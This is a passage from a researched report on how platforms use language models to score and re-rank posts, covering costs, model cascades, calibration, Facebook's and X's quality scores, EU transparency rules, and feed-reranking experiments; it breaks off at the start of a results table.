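Dobi and colleagues use about 3,000 tokens to explain a policy to the model and allow up to 100 for its answer. The estimates below use the same figures and add 100 tokens for the post. Because the policy is identical every time, the platform can pay the much lower rate for cached input, meaning text the model has already processed. The prices for GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Those for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna come from *Model prices* (2026), a comparison that was checked against companies' price lists in November.

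| Model | Price per million tokens (new input / cached input / output) | Cost per day for 500 million posts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 | $45,000 | $16 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | $750,000 | $274 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 / $40 | $3 million | $1.1 billion |

A large platform might pay less than these public prices by negotiating a discount or running its own model. But the costs could also be higher. If Luna wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer instead of 100, its daily cost would rise to $270,000. With short answers but the 65,000-token prompt that worked well for grading populist speeches, the daily cost would be about $355,000.

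Video costs more to score. Google says its Gemini models use about 100 tokens per second of video at the default resolution. At Google's list prices for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scoring 300 million 30-second videos a day with the same 3,000-token policy would cost about $370,000. A higher resolution, which helps the model read small text on screen, would raise this to about $910,000.

Checking claims is even more expensive. OpenAI charges $10 for 1,000 web searches, so one search for each of the 500 million posts would cost $5 million a day, not counting the cost of having the model read the results. A platform with its own search index might pay less, but it would still have good reason to check only the posts that make a factual claim and are starting to spread.

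Accuracy is now a bigger obstacle than cost to judging the text of posts, at least for a large company. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Says Grok AI to Scan Every Post on X* reports that Musk, who owns X, has said Grok will read every post on the platform, roughly 100 million a day. Cost still matters when a platform wants the strongest model to read every post, or wants evidence for every claim.

### Passing hard cases to a stronger model

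A cascade reduces the cost by having a cheap model read everything and pass only some posts to an expensive one. TikTok uses this approach for moderation. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage that compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and filters out 97.5 per cent of videos as low-risk. A language model built on Mistral-7B that can process video then judges the rest. The company puts the computing cost at 1.5 per cent of the cost of running that model on every video. In live tests, the system acted on 41 per cent more videos, and precision improved by 19 per cent.

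The weakness is that videos the first stage discards never reach the second model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their offline test could not measure it because they drew all 50,000 test videos from those that had passed the first stage.

A cascade can also ease the base-rate problem. Suppose Luna passes Astra 25 million of the 500 million posts in the earlier example, including 4.75 million of the 5 million demagogic ones. Demagogic posts then make up 19 per cent of Astra's input, instead of 1 per cent. If Astra has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it flags about 4.5 million posts correctly and 1 million wrongly, for a precision of 82 per cent. The system costs about $195,000 a day, compared with $3 million for Astra alone.

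That precision is probably too optimistic. The innocent posts that reach Astra are those Luna wrongly flagged as demagogic, so Astra is likely to misclassify more than 5 per cent of them. Recall may also be lower, because models detect charged words better than faulty reasoning. A weaker first stage could therefore discard calmly worded demagoguery, which is where a stronger model would be most useful.

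Some cascades pass a case to a more expensive model when the cheap model's answer seems unreliable, rather than when the content looks harmful. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes an early system, FrugalGPT, which trained a small model to decide whether each of the cheap model's answers was good enough. On one benchmark, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at a fifth of the cost. A checker that accepted most answers would save as much money, so low cost alone isn't evidence that a cascade works. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) notes that savings also shrink when the cheap model fails often, because more cases then require paying for both models.

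Another way to find unreliable answers is to ask several small models and send the cases where they disagree to a large one. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) reports results as good as the large model's at 40 per cent of its computing cost. This approach avoids training a checker, which frequent model updates can make obsolete. But if all the small models miss a false dilemma in a post, they will agree, and the post won't be sent to the large model.

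### What gets worse in use

Accuracy varies between languages. For each language, Tonneau and colleagues took the classifier that did best on the random tweets. The average precision of these classifiers was 23.1 per cent across five European languages, but 9.3 per cent across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The amount of training data did not explain the differences. English has the most data, yet its best classifier scored only 10.1 per cent, about the same as for Arabic. Classifiers did better where the groups targeted in research datasets resembled those targeted in real tweets. Part of the variation also arises because average precision tends to be lower where hate is rarer, and only 0.4 per cent of the English tweets were hateful.

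The classifiers were particularly weak at detecting political hate. It was common in the real tweets but relatively rare in research datasets. In 10 of the 12 samples, it made up a larger share of the hate that classifiers missed than of hate overall. A classifier meant to find demagoguery would have to be good at detecting this kind of material.

Newer systems should handle less widely spoken languages better. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, while its latest models cover the languages of 98 per cent of people online and are better at interpreting slang, emoji and regional code words. These are Meta's own claims, and the coverage figures don't show how accurately the models judge content in each language.

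News can change the base rate within weeks. Meta reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15 per cent in late 2025 to about 0.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 because of real-world events. A similar rise in demagoguery after a terrorist attack would by itself increase a classifier's precision. But the attack would also bring new names and slogans, and many angry posts that are not demagogic, which could reduce precision.

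Missing context causes errors that a better model can't always fix. For example, classifiers wrongly rated as hateful a tweet that was a reply saying only "illegal migrants, they say it themselves". It may well have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the earlier tweet. Irony is similarly difficult, because the same words can be an insult or a joke about people who use that insult. Halevy and colleagues write that even human reviewers often struggle to determine intent. A post's meaning may also depend on how its text and image combine. "Our lovely new neighbours" is friendly above a photo of a street party and menacing above a photo of a burnt-out house, but a model that reads only the text would score the two posts alike.

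Scores can also shift when nothing about the posts has changed. Dobi and colleagues found a double-digit spread in recall among the models they compared, so replacing one model with another can change which posts a system catches. An update that raised every score equally could still change the ranking, because newly scored posts would have an unearned advantage over posts scored before the update. Software bugs can also add errors. One in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals at Meta, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

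### Calibration and random audits

A demagoguery score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency, so that about 80 per cent of the posts that score 0.8 are demagogic. To check, a platform can have people label a random sample of those posts. If they find that only 30 per cent are demagogic, the platform can treat a raw score of 0.8 as a probability of 0.3. Without this correction, a penalty proportional to the score would be far larger than the evidence justifies.

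Instagram Engineering's undated article *Five things I learned about working on content quality at Instagram* describes how a team checked whether each experiment had improved quality. The team first labeled posts by hand, but the results were too uncertain to show even whether quality had risen or fallen. It then used a smaller number of human labels to calibrate a classifier and applied the calibrated scores to the whole experiment. It also calculated precision and recall every day to catch a failing model early.

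When Instagram gathered posts to recommend, the team used a high-precision filter to remove the clearest violations. At the ranking stage, a second model scored the remaining posts each time a user opened the page, using comments and other reactions as well as the content. Such a model can learn from how people respond, but it has to run on every request, which would take a lot of computation with a large language model.

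Raw scores were so volatile that a fixed threshold could filter far more or far fewer posts from one day to the next. Instagram therefore switched to percentiles, filtering a set share of the highest-scoring posts instead of every post above, say, 0.8. This keeps the volume steady, but a rule that downranks the top 1 per cent of posts for demagoguery would hit the same share on the day after a riot as on a quiet Sunday, even if demagoguery had surged. Daily calibration avoids this problem but requires fresh labels.

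Those labels should come from a random sample of all posts. Meta estimates precision by rechecking posts it has already acted on (*Precision*, 2025), which can reveal wrong removals but not violations its systems missed. A random sample can reveal both, although it is inefficient when the target is rare. If 1 per cent of posts are demagogic, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 demagogic posts, enough to estimate a recall of 90 per cent to within about 6 points. A language with 1 per cent of the posts would contribute only about one demagogic post to that sample, so it needs its own sample.

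Pinterest makes sampling more efficient by choosing widely seen and risky-looking items more often, then giving them less weight in the calculation to undo the distortion. Dobi and colleagues report that using risk scores in this way produced 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample. A language model labels the items, and the team regularly compares its labels with human ones. The team can also correct the measured share for the model's known error rates:

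True share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example at the start of this section, the classifier flags 5.85 per cent of all posts. With a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives 0.85 / 85, or 1 per cent, which is the correct share. If the platform instead believed the false-positive rate was 5.5 per cent, it would get about 0.4 per cent. When the target is rare, a small mistake about the error rate can more than halve the estimate.

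The human labels can drift as well. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025 because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. A platform can separate such changes from real ones by having new reviewers and new models judge a fixed set of posts that experts have labelled. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a set that Pinterest maintains for this purpose. For demagoguery, the platform would have to add new posts regularly, because slogans change from year to year and a model may not recognise the latest ones.

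## Which quality scores have platforms put into their feeds?

Facebook added a quality score to its feed in 2013, and X now uses its AI model, Grok, to score posts and replies. The scores that platforms have disclosed measure users' approval, the quality of a source, low effort, spam or safety, and none measures honesty or demagoguery.

### Facebook's experiments

Facebook's 2013 score applied to posts from Pages, the public profiles of businesses, publishers and other organisations. According to Kacholia's *Showing More High Quality Content*, the company first surveyed thousands of people about what makes a Page's posts good. It asked whether they would trust the source, recommend the post to others, or call it "a low quality post or meme", and whether the post was genuinely interesting or just meant to collect likes.

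Engineers used the answers to build a machine learning system that weighed more than a thousand factors, including how often users hid a Page's posts, how complete the Page's profile was, and whether its fans overlapped with the fans of Pages already considered good. Facebook then added the system's result to its ranking formula.

None of these scores requires reading the post. A tenants' group with an unfinished profile and few fans in common with established Pages could score badly however good its posts were. The survey question about trust comes closest to measuring honesty, but it measures what readers think of a source, and they may trust one that misleads them.

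Facebook tested the new ranking on 21 million users for a week. These users liked, commented on and shared the high-scoring posts more, and they hid fewer stories overall. The rise in likes is weak evidence that people preferred the new feed, because almost any post gets more likes when a platform shows it higher up. The fall in hidden stories is better evidence. Facebook did not report that ranking for quality reduced engagement in this test.

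In November 2020, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel of The New York Times reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad for the world. In an experiment, the company trained a model to predict which posts users would rate this way, and demoted them. People then saw fewer of these posts but opened Facebook less often.

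Facebook's team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in the feed, but visits did not fall, and Facebook adopted this version. In the earlier example of three posts about rents, this would be like choosing a quality weight of 0.4 over 0.6 because the higher weight had reduced visits too much.

The episode shows that Facebook limited the influence of a quality score to protect its traffic. Users may not have valued the posts that the stronger version demoted, since people may open an app out of habit or anger. The model may also have picked the wrong posts, because a user might call an accurate report of a massacre, or a fair argument by a political opponent, bad for the world. A model trained on such answers predicts disapproval, which only partly overlaps with demagoguery.

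The same newspaper report describes a publisher score called "news ecosystem quality", which drew on signals about the quality of each publisher's journalism. It normally played a small part in ranking. After the 2020 American election, Facebook temporarily gave it more weight to counter false claims about the vote, and large mainstream outlets became more visible and strongly partisan Pages less visible. Of all the scores Facebook has used, this one came closest to measuring honesty, but it had the limits of any source rating.

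Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since reduced some of its demotions. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes. It also said that it had been demoting too many posts merely because its systems predicted they might break a rule. It planned to drop most of these demotions and to require more confidence for the rest.

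Large language models are now entering Meta's ranking systems for reasons other than scoring quality. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, quote Zuckerberg as telling investors that the company was working on merging such models with the systems that recommend posts and choose advertisements. A model that can process a post's text could help judge its quality, but it could equally help predict who will click on it. Zuckerberg's statement doesn't commit Meta to a quality score.

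### X's main ranker does not judge quality

X has published much more about its ranking than Meta has. It released parts of its code in March 2023 and a major update in September 2025. In January 2026 it published a rewritten system in a separate repository, which it expanded in May and August.

The main ranker in the 2026 code, called Phoenix, predicts engagement. It represents users, posts and authors as numbers and is trained on records of who engaged with what. The May version did not use a post's text. For the activist's post about the 400 flats, it would estimate how likely a particular user was to like, reply to or report it, but not whether the post blamed newcomers unfairly.

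X combines these predictions into the weighted sum described earlier and then adjusts the result. JOPR lists five adjustments in the August code, none of which is a quality score. X pushes posts with a negative total to the bottom, gives some little-seen posts a chance, and reduces the scores of further posts by the same author. It also multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and spreads out similar posts.

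A model's judgment of the content can still affect what users see through a separate visibility system, which decides whether to show a post normally, put it behind a warning or drop it. The system applies 26 more checks to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A post that passes these checks gets no credit for being better than another that passes, whereas the proposal is to rank posts by how good they are.

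### Grox scores each post

X's content judgments come from a service called Grox. Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, traces how it worked in the May 2026 code:

1. A stream supplies posts to Grox, and a plan determines which checks to run on each one.
2. For the check that produces the quality score, Grox sends the post to a Grok model with written instructions.
3. The model returns a description of the post, topic tags, a quality score, a "slop" score and several other fields.
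4. Grox saves these fields so that other parts of X can use them.

YouMind's *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control*, a guide for people who want more reach, gives a range of 0 to 1 for quality and 1 to 3 for "slop", which is slang for low-effort content, especially text and images mass-produced with AI. The guide also calls a quality score of 0.4 a "line of life and death". That is probably too strong, since Aras found that the public code doesn't show how the live system uses all these fields.

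X has not published the instructions that define quality for Grok. The file containing this check is named "banger initial screen", and "banger" is slang for a hit, so X may be looking for posts that could become popular. If so, the activist's post could score well, because it is clear, specific and provocative. But the file name is weak evidence of what the instructions contain, and they could also mention accuracy or fairness.

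### Grok rates replies from 0 to 3

Grox has a separate check for replies, which takes account of the surrounding conversation. Suppose the council candidate posts her claim that burglaries rose by half, and a resident replies, "They've fallen to two since then." The reply means little on its own, but a model given the candidate's post as well can identify it as a relevant correction. The model then gives the reply a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3.

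According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blogger's reading of the code that X released on 13 August 2026, if Grok gives the reply 0, X saves that score to use when ordering replies and normally attaches a label that can limit how many people see the reply. X runs this check only if the author of the original post, or the person receiving the reply, has more than 15,000 followers. The resident's correction would therefore get a score under the candidate's post, but not under the same post by someone with 500 followers.

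In another check, a language model reads the thread and picks out posts that look like coordinated spam. Ordinary code then discards the result if the newest reply is not among those posts, if the original author has already replied to that reply's author, or if the model picked out only one post. Otherwise, X gives the suspicious posts a score of 0 and normally labels them.

These rules are a sensible defence against the model's mistakes, because nothing happens if it wrongly picks out a single reply. But they would not stop the model from mistaking ten tenants who make the same complaint about their fire doors for an organised campaign.

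X exempts government accounts and accounts with a high internal reputation score from the label. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that in some cases the code skips the label for an exempt account but still saves the score of 0, so X can demote the reply without labelling it. The blogger could not tell from the code how often this happens.

The difference matters to people using "Under the Hood", a tool X released the same day. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report, people who have posted at least ten times in a month can download a file of the labels on their account and posts. If the tool reports only labels, an exempt official whose reply scored 0 would find no record of that score in the file. This is an inference from the code, as Onyx Digital Intelligence had not seen a real file.

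### Changes since August

X's later changes mostly concern engagement and attempts to manufacture it. Musk said in October that X was developing models to predict more accurately how long users look at a post and whether they read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X did not explain how much weight these predictions would have in ranking. Compared with likes, they might favor the careful explanation of a rent bill, but they would also favor a gripping conspiracy theory.

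The reply-bait labels that X added in November are a more direct judgment of the content. A Grok-based check applies them, along with similar labels for posts that push people to share or click. When X builds a feed, it looks up the labels of the top 200 candidate posts.

If X has switched on the rule that removes reply points from posts labeled as reply bait, the effect could be large. In the example about rents, predicted replies supplied 0.40 of the angry post's engagement score of 0.45. With the label, the post would keep only the 0.05 from likes and fall from first place to last. But the label depends on how a post asks for attention, so the same post without a plea for replies would keep all its points, even if it blamed newcomers just as unfairly.

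X has also kept adjusting its spam labels for replies. The labels last 30 days and cover gibberish, very fast replies and AI-written slop. In late November X stopped applying them to people who answer a post that mentions them by name, and it later exempted people who answer a reply to their own post. Before these changes, X had evidently been labelling ordinary conversation as spam.

X had built, but not switched on, a feature in the public code that would cut the scores of some posts from strangers by 70 per cent for what X calls "negativity". Although the name suggests hostility, a post counts as negative if it gets more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. The tenant's complaint about the fire might count as negative because neighbours wanted to spread the news.

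### What the scores measure

The table sets out what the companies' descriptions and the public code support. For X's quality score, even the general subject is uncertain.

| Score or label | What it measures | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's score for Pages, 2013 | Whether users would consider a Page's posts good | Raised or lowered posts |
| Facebook's "bad for the world" model, 2020 | Whether users would disapprove of a post | Demoted posts, weakly in the adopted version |
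| Facebook's news ecosystem quality, 2020 | The quality of a publisher's journalism | Small, except for a period after the election |
| X's quality score, 2026 | Undisclosed, possibly a post's promise | Undisclosed |
| X's slop score, 2026 | Apparently low effort | Undisclosed |
| X's reply score, 2026 | The value of a reply in its conversation, by undisclosed criteria | A 0 demotes the reply and usually adds a label |
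| X's labels for bait, 2026 | Attempts to push people to reply, share or click | Meant to cancel the matching engagement points |

X also has Grok check posts for gore, adult content and violence, which are safety issues. If X has labelled a post as insulting people, it keeps the post out of the For You feeds of users who don't follow the account. The insult label overlaps with demagoguery more than the spam labels do, but it would miss the activist's calm question about when the newcomers will go, and it could catch the tenant who called negligent officials a disgrace.

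None of these scores measures honesty, or demagoguery as Roberts-Miller defines it, so their use is little evidence of whether a platform could rank by those qualities. They do show that a platform can run a language model on a very large number of posts and act on the results, and that companies have mostly done so where the target is easier to define or the commercial case is clearer. Because spam drives users away, a spam score would have more defenders inside the company than a score that demoted popular politicians' posts.

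### The audit of X's older code

In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published the most systematic check of how X uses Grok's judgments. They examined the repository that X updated in September 2025, not the rewritten one from 2026, because they had begun work before the new one appeared and X's help pages still referred to the older one. Their findings may not apply to the current system.

X's repository has about 615,000 lines, so the analysis worked backwards from the code that assembles a user's feed rather than going through everything from beginning to end. For each decision, such as removing a post as spam, it traced the information the decision depended on, then whatever had produced that information, until it reached either an explanation or something X had not released. It also checked that the live feed, as the release defined it, could reach each piece of code.

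Without that last step, they would have wrongly reported 36 references to missing settings as gaps in the current system. Those references were in old code from 2023 that the newer feed no longer used.

They sorted the parts of the system by how much an outsider can learn about them. Some are fully open. X's reputation score for accounts, for example, starts from PageRank, which measures how well connected an account is through the people who follow it:

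Reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank), limited to the range 0 to 100

An account with a PageRank of 0.0000002 gets a score of about 50, before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. Anyone can check that calculation, but for other parts X has published only the rule, not the live values. For example, the public code multiplies the score of a stranger's reply by 0.75 twice, leaving 56 per cent, but X can change both numbers without changing that code.

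Grok's judgments are even less open, because the code requests them but doesn't include the model or its instructions. When this layer is on, it attaches 13 pieces of information to each post, including a slop score, a "sunny score", a political inclination, topic information, and flags for gore, adult content, spam, violence and low quality.

Four filters can remove posts that Grok has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Grok's annotations also feed into the ranking model and into an adjustment of the final score. If Grok judged a post to be low quality, that could therefore have lowered the post's rank without removing it, but the release doesn't show whether this happened or how large the effect was. The Grok layer and the four filters are off by default in the public code, but X sets the live values elsewhere.

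The political label sorts posts into categories that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics, and it doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can record how many left, right and neutral posts each user saw, together with the user's ID. This recording is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether anything else would use the records if X turned it on.

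In all, they found 13 places where working code depends on something X did not release, including the two ranking models, Grok's instructions, the definitions of its labels, and the live values of 30 ranking weights. The August 2026 release included the newer system's ranking weights but not Grok's instructions.

### What outsiders cannot check

Without the definitions, nobody outside X can tell what makes a post count as low quality. Bekavac and Mayer warn against guessing from the name. They cite files from Meta's AI agent, Muse, that someone posted online in September 2026. The agent's "safety blocklist" of websites included those of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press, and the list's name doesn't show why they were blocked.

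Outsiders also can't measure how often the scores are wrong or whether they favour one side. X doesn't show researchers the quality scores, so they can't test for slant by publishing matched left-wing and right-wing posts there. They could ask the public version of Grok to rate the same posts, but a different prompt can change a model's judgments, so its ratings might not reflect the scores X uses.

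Even if X published the prompt, researchers would also need a sample of the language model's stored answers to audit the system. The model can produce a different answer when it is run again on the same post, but X stores one answer per post and reuses it, so that answer is the one that affects the author.

The rest of the 2026 release has a similar limit. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* notes that the downloadable ranking model is a small demonstration version, while X runs a larger one. Outsiders can study how such a model works, but they can't use it to find out why a particular post ranked where it did. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, criticized the January 2026 release more broadly. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, he calls the code "redacted" and worries that it gives a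 false impression that outsiders can audit X.

Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to release all of X's code and to invite independent reviewers to compare it with the live system, according to It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*. That comparison would settle the question if the reviewers had full access. The article describes Musk's record on such promises as mixed.

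### Reasons for secrecy

X left out the prompts "to reduce gameability of the system", according to a comment in the code. A spammer who knew exactly what makes a reply score 0 could write replies that avoid that score. Companies also treat ranking methods as trade secrets, because competitors could copy them.

Bekavac and Mayer accept that a platform will keep some things confidential for these reasons. But they argue that secrecy still puts the most important decisions beyond independent scrutiny, and that outsiders can't judge whether a given omission is justified. Some disclosures would also carry little risk. If X reported that human reviewers disagreed with a fifth of its zeros, spammers would learn almost nothing about how to avoid a zero. The same is true of error rates for each language or for posts from each political side. The risk of gaming is a good reason to keep some prompts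 secret, but it doesn't justify withholding evidence of accuracy.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a middle way between full publication and secrecy. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections, public health, fundamental rights and similar matters. The law lists the design of recommendation systems as a source of risk.

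Several of its articles bear on quality scores:

- Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommendation system in plain language.
- Article 17 requires it to give users a reason when it restricts the visibility of their posts, which can include demotion.
- Article 15 requires it to report indicators of the accuracy of its automated moderation and the possible rate of error.
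- Article 40 gives approved researchers access to non-public data that they need to study the risks.

None of these requires a platform to publish its prompts. Onyx Digital Intelligence points out that X therefore doesn't appear to break the law by withholding them, but that the law also has no general exemption for information that might help people game a system. An EU user whose reply scored 0 might be entitled to an explanation. The blogger, who writes from South Africa, notes that users there have no equivalent right.

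X's code counts how often the spam checks flag a post, how often the model returns a faulty answer and how often X skips a label. The blogger also argues that X must therefore already have the accuracy figures that Article 15 calls for, but these counts can't show how many flags were wrong. Measuring that requires people to review a sample.

Researchers could do that review themselves under Article 40. The article neither mentions nor excludes source code, but a request for data may be more useful. Bekavac and Mayer recommend asking for the prompts and label definitions, the accuracy of each label, the live settings and a sample of stored annotations. If researchers received 1,000 posts that Grok had marked as low quality, and raters from opposing political sides agreed with 600 of the marks, precision would be 60 per cent.

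A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information. Access under these rules still avoids much of the problem with publication, because researchers must protect what they receive and spammers don't see it.

The process depends on the platform's cooperation. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. In January 2026, it extended a separate investigation to cover how X manages the risks of its recommendation system.

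## What happens to users when feeds are re-ranked by such scores?

Researchers can test re-ranking without a platform's cooperation by changing the feed after it reaches the user's browser. The method only works if a post's position affects whether people read it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the same posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40 per cent, though participants rarely said position had influenced them. Position made no clear difference to how trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. Downranking a misleading post can therefore reduce its readership without making the remaining readers more suspicious.

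### Changing the feed inside the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, X's server sends the browser a batch of about 35 posts, including ads. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe a browser extension that intercepts this batch and sends it to the researchers' own server, where models score the text of the posts and the server reorders them. The extension then passes the reordered batch to the page, which displays it as if it had come straight from X. The first load takes about three seconds longer for all participants, including the control group.

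The extension can't re-rank feeds in the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling. It also receives only the posts that X has already selected, so it can't search the whole platform for better ones. Stanford University (2025) reports that the team has released its code so that others can build their own ranking systems.

### Ten days with less partisan hostility

In the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign, Piccardi and colleagues used the extension to test whether hostile political posts increase affective polarization. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

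Their scoring system was a small cascade. A RoBERTa model first picked out the political posts, with an F1 of 0.91 on 300 posts labelled by people. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, asking whether it expressed:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
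- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters
- a biased view of politicised facts

A post counted as hostile if the model answered yes to at least four questions about it. The questions came from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which compared GPT-4's answers with human ratings on 200 posts. For the typical question, agreement was 0.65, where 0 is chance. The experiment on X used the faster but weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the model took more than eight seconds to answer a question, the system recorded a no.

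The eight questions overlap with demagoguery only where the in-group and the out-group are political parties. The activist's post about the 400 flats attacks newcomers, so it might get a yes for social distance and another for bias, but two are too few for the post to count. A post calling for the other party's voters to be driven out of town would probably qualify.

The system classified a third of the political posts in participants' feeds as hostile, or about 11 per cent of all posts. The rate assumed earlier for demagoguery was 1 per cent, so the base-rate problem is much milder here.

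The system moved each hostile post down by its position times its score times 10, so a post in fifth place with a score of 4 would drop 200 places. Because the median participant saw only 94 posts a day, such a demotion was close to removal for most readers. Although Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, correctly told Northeastern University "We didn't remove anything", participants saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than the control group.

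The 1,256 people who completed the experiment were all Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and saw at least some political posts. They had a normal feed for three days, then either an altered feed or, in the control groups, the original for seven days. The part of the experiment that reduced hostile posts had 727 participants. At the end, those with the altered feed rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

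The other 529 participants were in a parallel experiment that added hostile posts from their own political side. Those who got the extra posts ended up 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party. The two experiments had opposite effects, as predicted, which is more convincing than either result alone. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans in either experiment.

The two experiments had effects of similar size, although the first moved an average of 85 posts a day lower in the feed and the second added only 11. This may be because the added posts were among the highest-scoring available, but both estimates of the effect are imprecise.

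Participants also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys in the feed while hostile posts were being held back. This difference had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place a day after the experiment, so it can't show whether the warmer feelings towards the other party lasted longer.

Every post the system demoted was political, so the altered feeds contained less politics as well as less hostility, and either change could explain the results. A group whose feeds lost the same number of ordinary political posts would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

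### Five algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The team altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for people who used any of them on a computer. Judges picked three algorithms from a competition entered by researchers from several universities, and the organisers added two of their own. The team randomly assigned participants to one of the five algorithms or to a control group about twice as large as each of the other groups. The final sample was 9,386 people.

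The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, though the algorithms started on different dates. By the last survey, in January, participants had spent roughly three to four months with altered feeds. The extension usually sent up to 50 posts at a time for ranking, and it could also insert and delete posts. The server took half a second to reply to everyone, including the control group, so that a slower feed could not explain the results.

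**Uprank Bridging** ranked posts and comments higher if they had qualities that might help people talk across political divides. It used experimental classifiers from Perspective, the toxicity detector mentioned earlier. Google's Jigsaw unit, which develops Perspective, paid for part of this work. The classifiers look for six "bridging attributes": reasoning, personal stories, curiosity, compassion, respect, and affinity (references to shared interests or outlooks). The overall score was the unweighted average of the six attribute scores.

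Jigsaw built these classifiers by training a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on nearly 12,000 comments that people had rated. In tests, the chance that a classifier would score a comment with the attribute above one without it ranged from 86 per cent for affinity to 96 per cent for respect. A seventh classifier, for nuance, reached 88 per cent, but Stray and colleagues dropped it because in practice it mostly responded to comment length. Nuance was the attribute closest to balance, since the classifier was supposed to identify comments that included several points of view.

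**Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same six attributes but subtracted points for harmful ones:

Score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Toxicity is the average of four classifiers, including those for insults and threats. Persuasion covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and "alienation", which includes framing a statement as us versus them. This trial came closest to ranking by demagoguery, but its weights don't suit that purpose. Because scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation often occurred together, the researchers combined them, which left each with a weight of only 1/18, compared with 1/8 for insults. If the activist's post scored 0.9 for alienation, it would lose 0.05 points, while the tenant's post would lose 0.11 if it scored 0.9 for insult because it calls negligent officials a disgrace.

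**Diverse Approval** replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that supporters of both parties were expected to like. GPT-4o-mini rated each candidate post from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. A post needed at least a 3 on both ratings. The algorithm then prioritised posts by the lower of the two ratings. This is similar to scoring the hospital posts by their approval in the less favourable group, but it uses a model's guesses instead of real votes. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check those guesses against what Republicans and Democrats thought.

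**Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that might surprise people about either side, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California. GPT-4o chose them from several hundred sources and screened out posts that it rated too high on outrage-bait, conspiracy theories or frivolity, among other faults. The team set the cut-offs by judging sample posts themselves. The algorithm also used posts in which a source that the user would normally agree with took an unexpected position.

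**Add News** inserted posts from 95 news outlets that both NewsGuard and a similar service, Ad Fontes, rated as highly reliable. Half the weight went to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. A language model matched the stories to subjects the user had been seeing. The added posts made up at most 15 per cent of a day's posts. No model judged the quality of the individual stories, so this was a test of source ratings.

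### Small gains and some costs

Stray and colleagues measured affective polarization with an index that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about being friends with supporters of each party. The table shows the main results compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a result unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.05).

| Algorithm | Polarization (standard deviations) | User experience (standard deviations) | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X | Minutes a day on Reddit |
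|---|---|---|---|---|---|
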